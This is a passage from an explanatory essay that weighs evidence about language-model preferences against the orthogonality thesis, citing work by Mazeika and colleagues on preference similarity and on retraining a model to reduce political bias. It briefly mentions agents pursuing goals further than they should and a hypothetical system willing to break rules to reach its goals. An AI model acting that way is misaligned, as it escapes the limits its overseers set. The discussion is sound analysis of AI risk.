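None of this evidence could refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about the minds that could exist. Helpful chatbots don't show that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible. The finding that comes closest to counting against the thesis is that more capable models have more similar preferences, which might suggest that intelligence leads to particular goals. Mazeika and colleagues think the likely cause is that developers train large models on much the same text. If so, the similarity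 doesn't show that every intelligent mind would come to share those preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations that weren't part of the training. If the model kept its other abilities, this is a modest example of changing a system's preferences without changing its capabilities, though it is far from giving a superintelligence a goal like making paperclips.

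If training naturally produced agents that pursue one goal at the expense of everything else, we might expect to see early signs in today's models, such as a strong preference that shaped their work on every task. Researchers have instead found many preferences, most of them mild, and agents that sometimes lose track of their goal and sometimes pursue it further than they should. That makes present methods less likely to produce a single-minded superintelligence, such as a pure paperclip maximiser. It is weaker evidence about systems that developers train in new ways, and it does little to rule out a system with many goals that is willing to break rules to achieve them.
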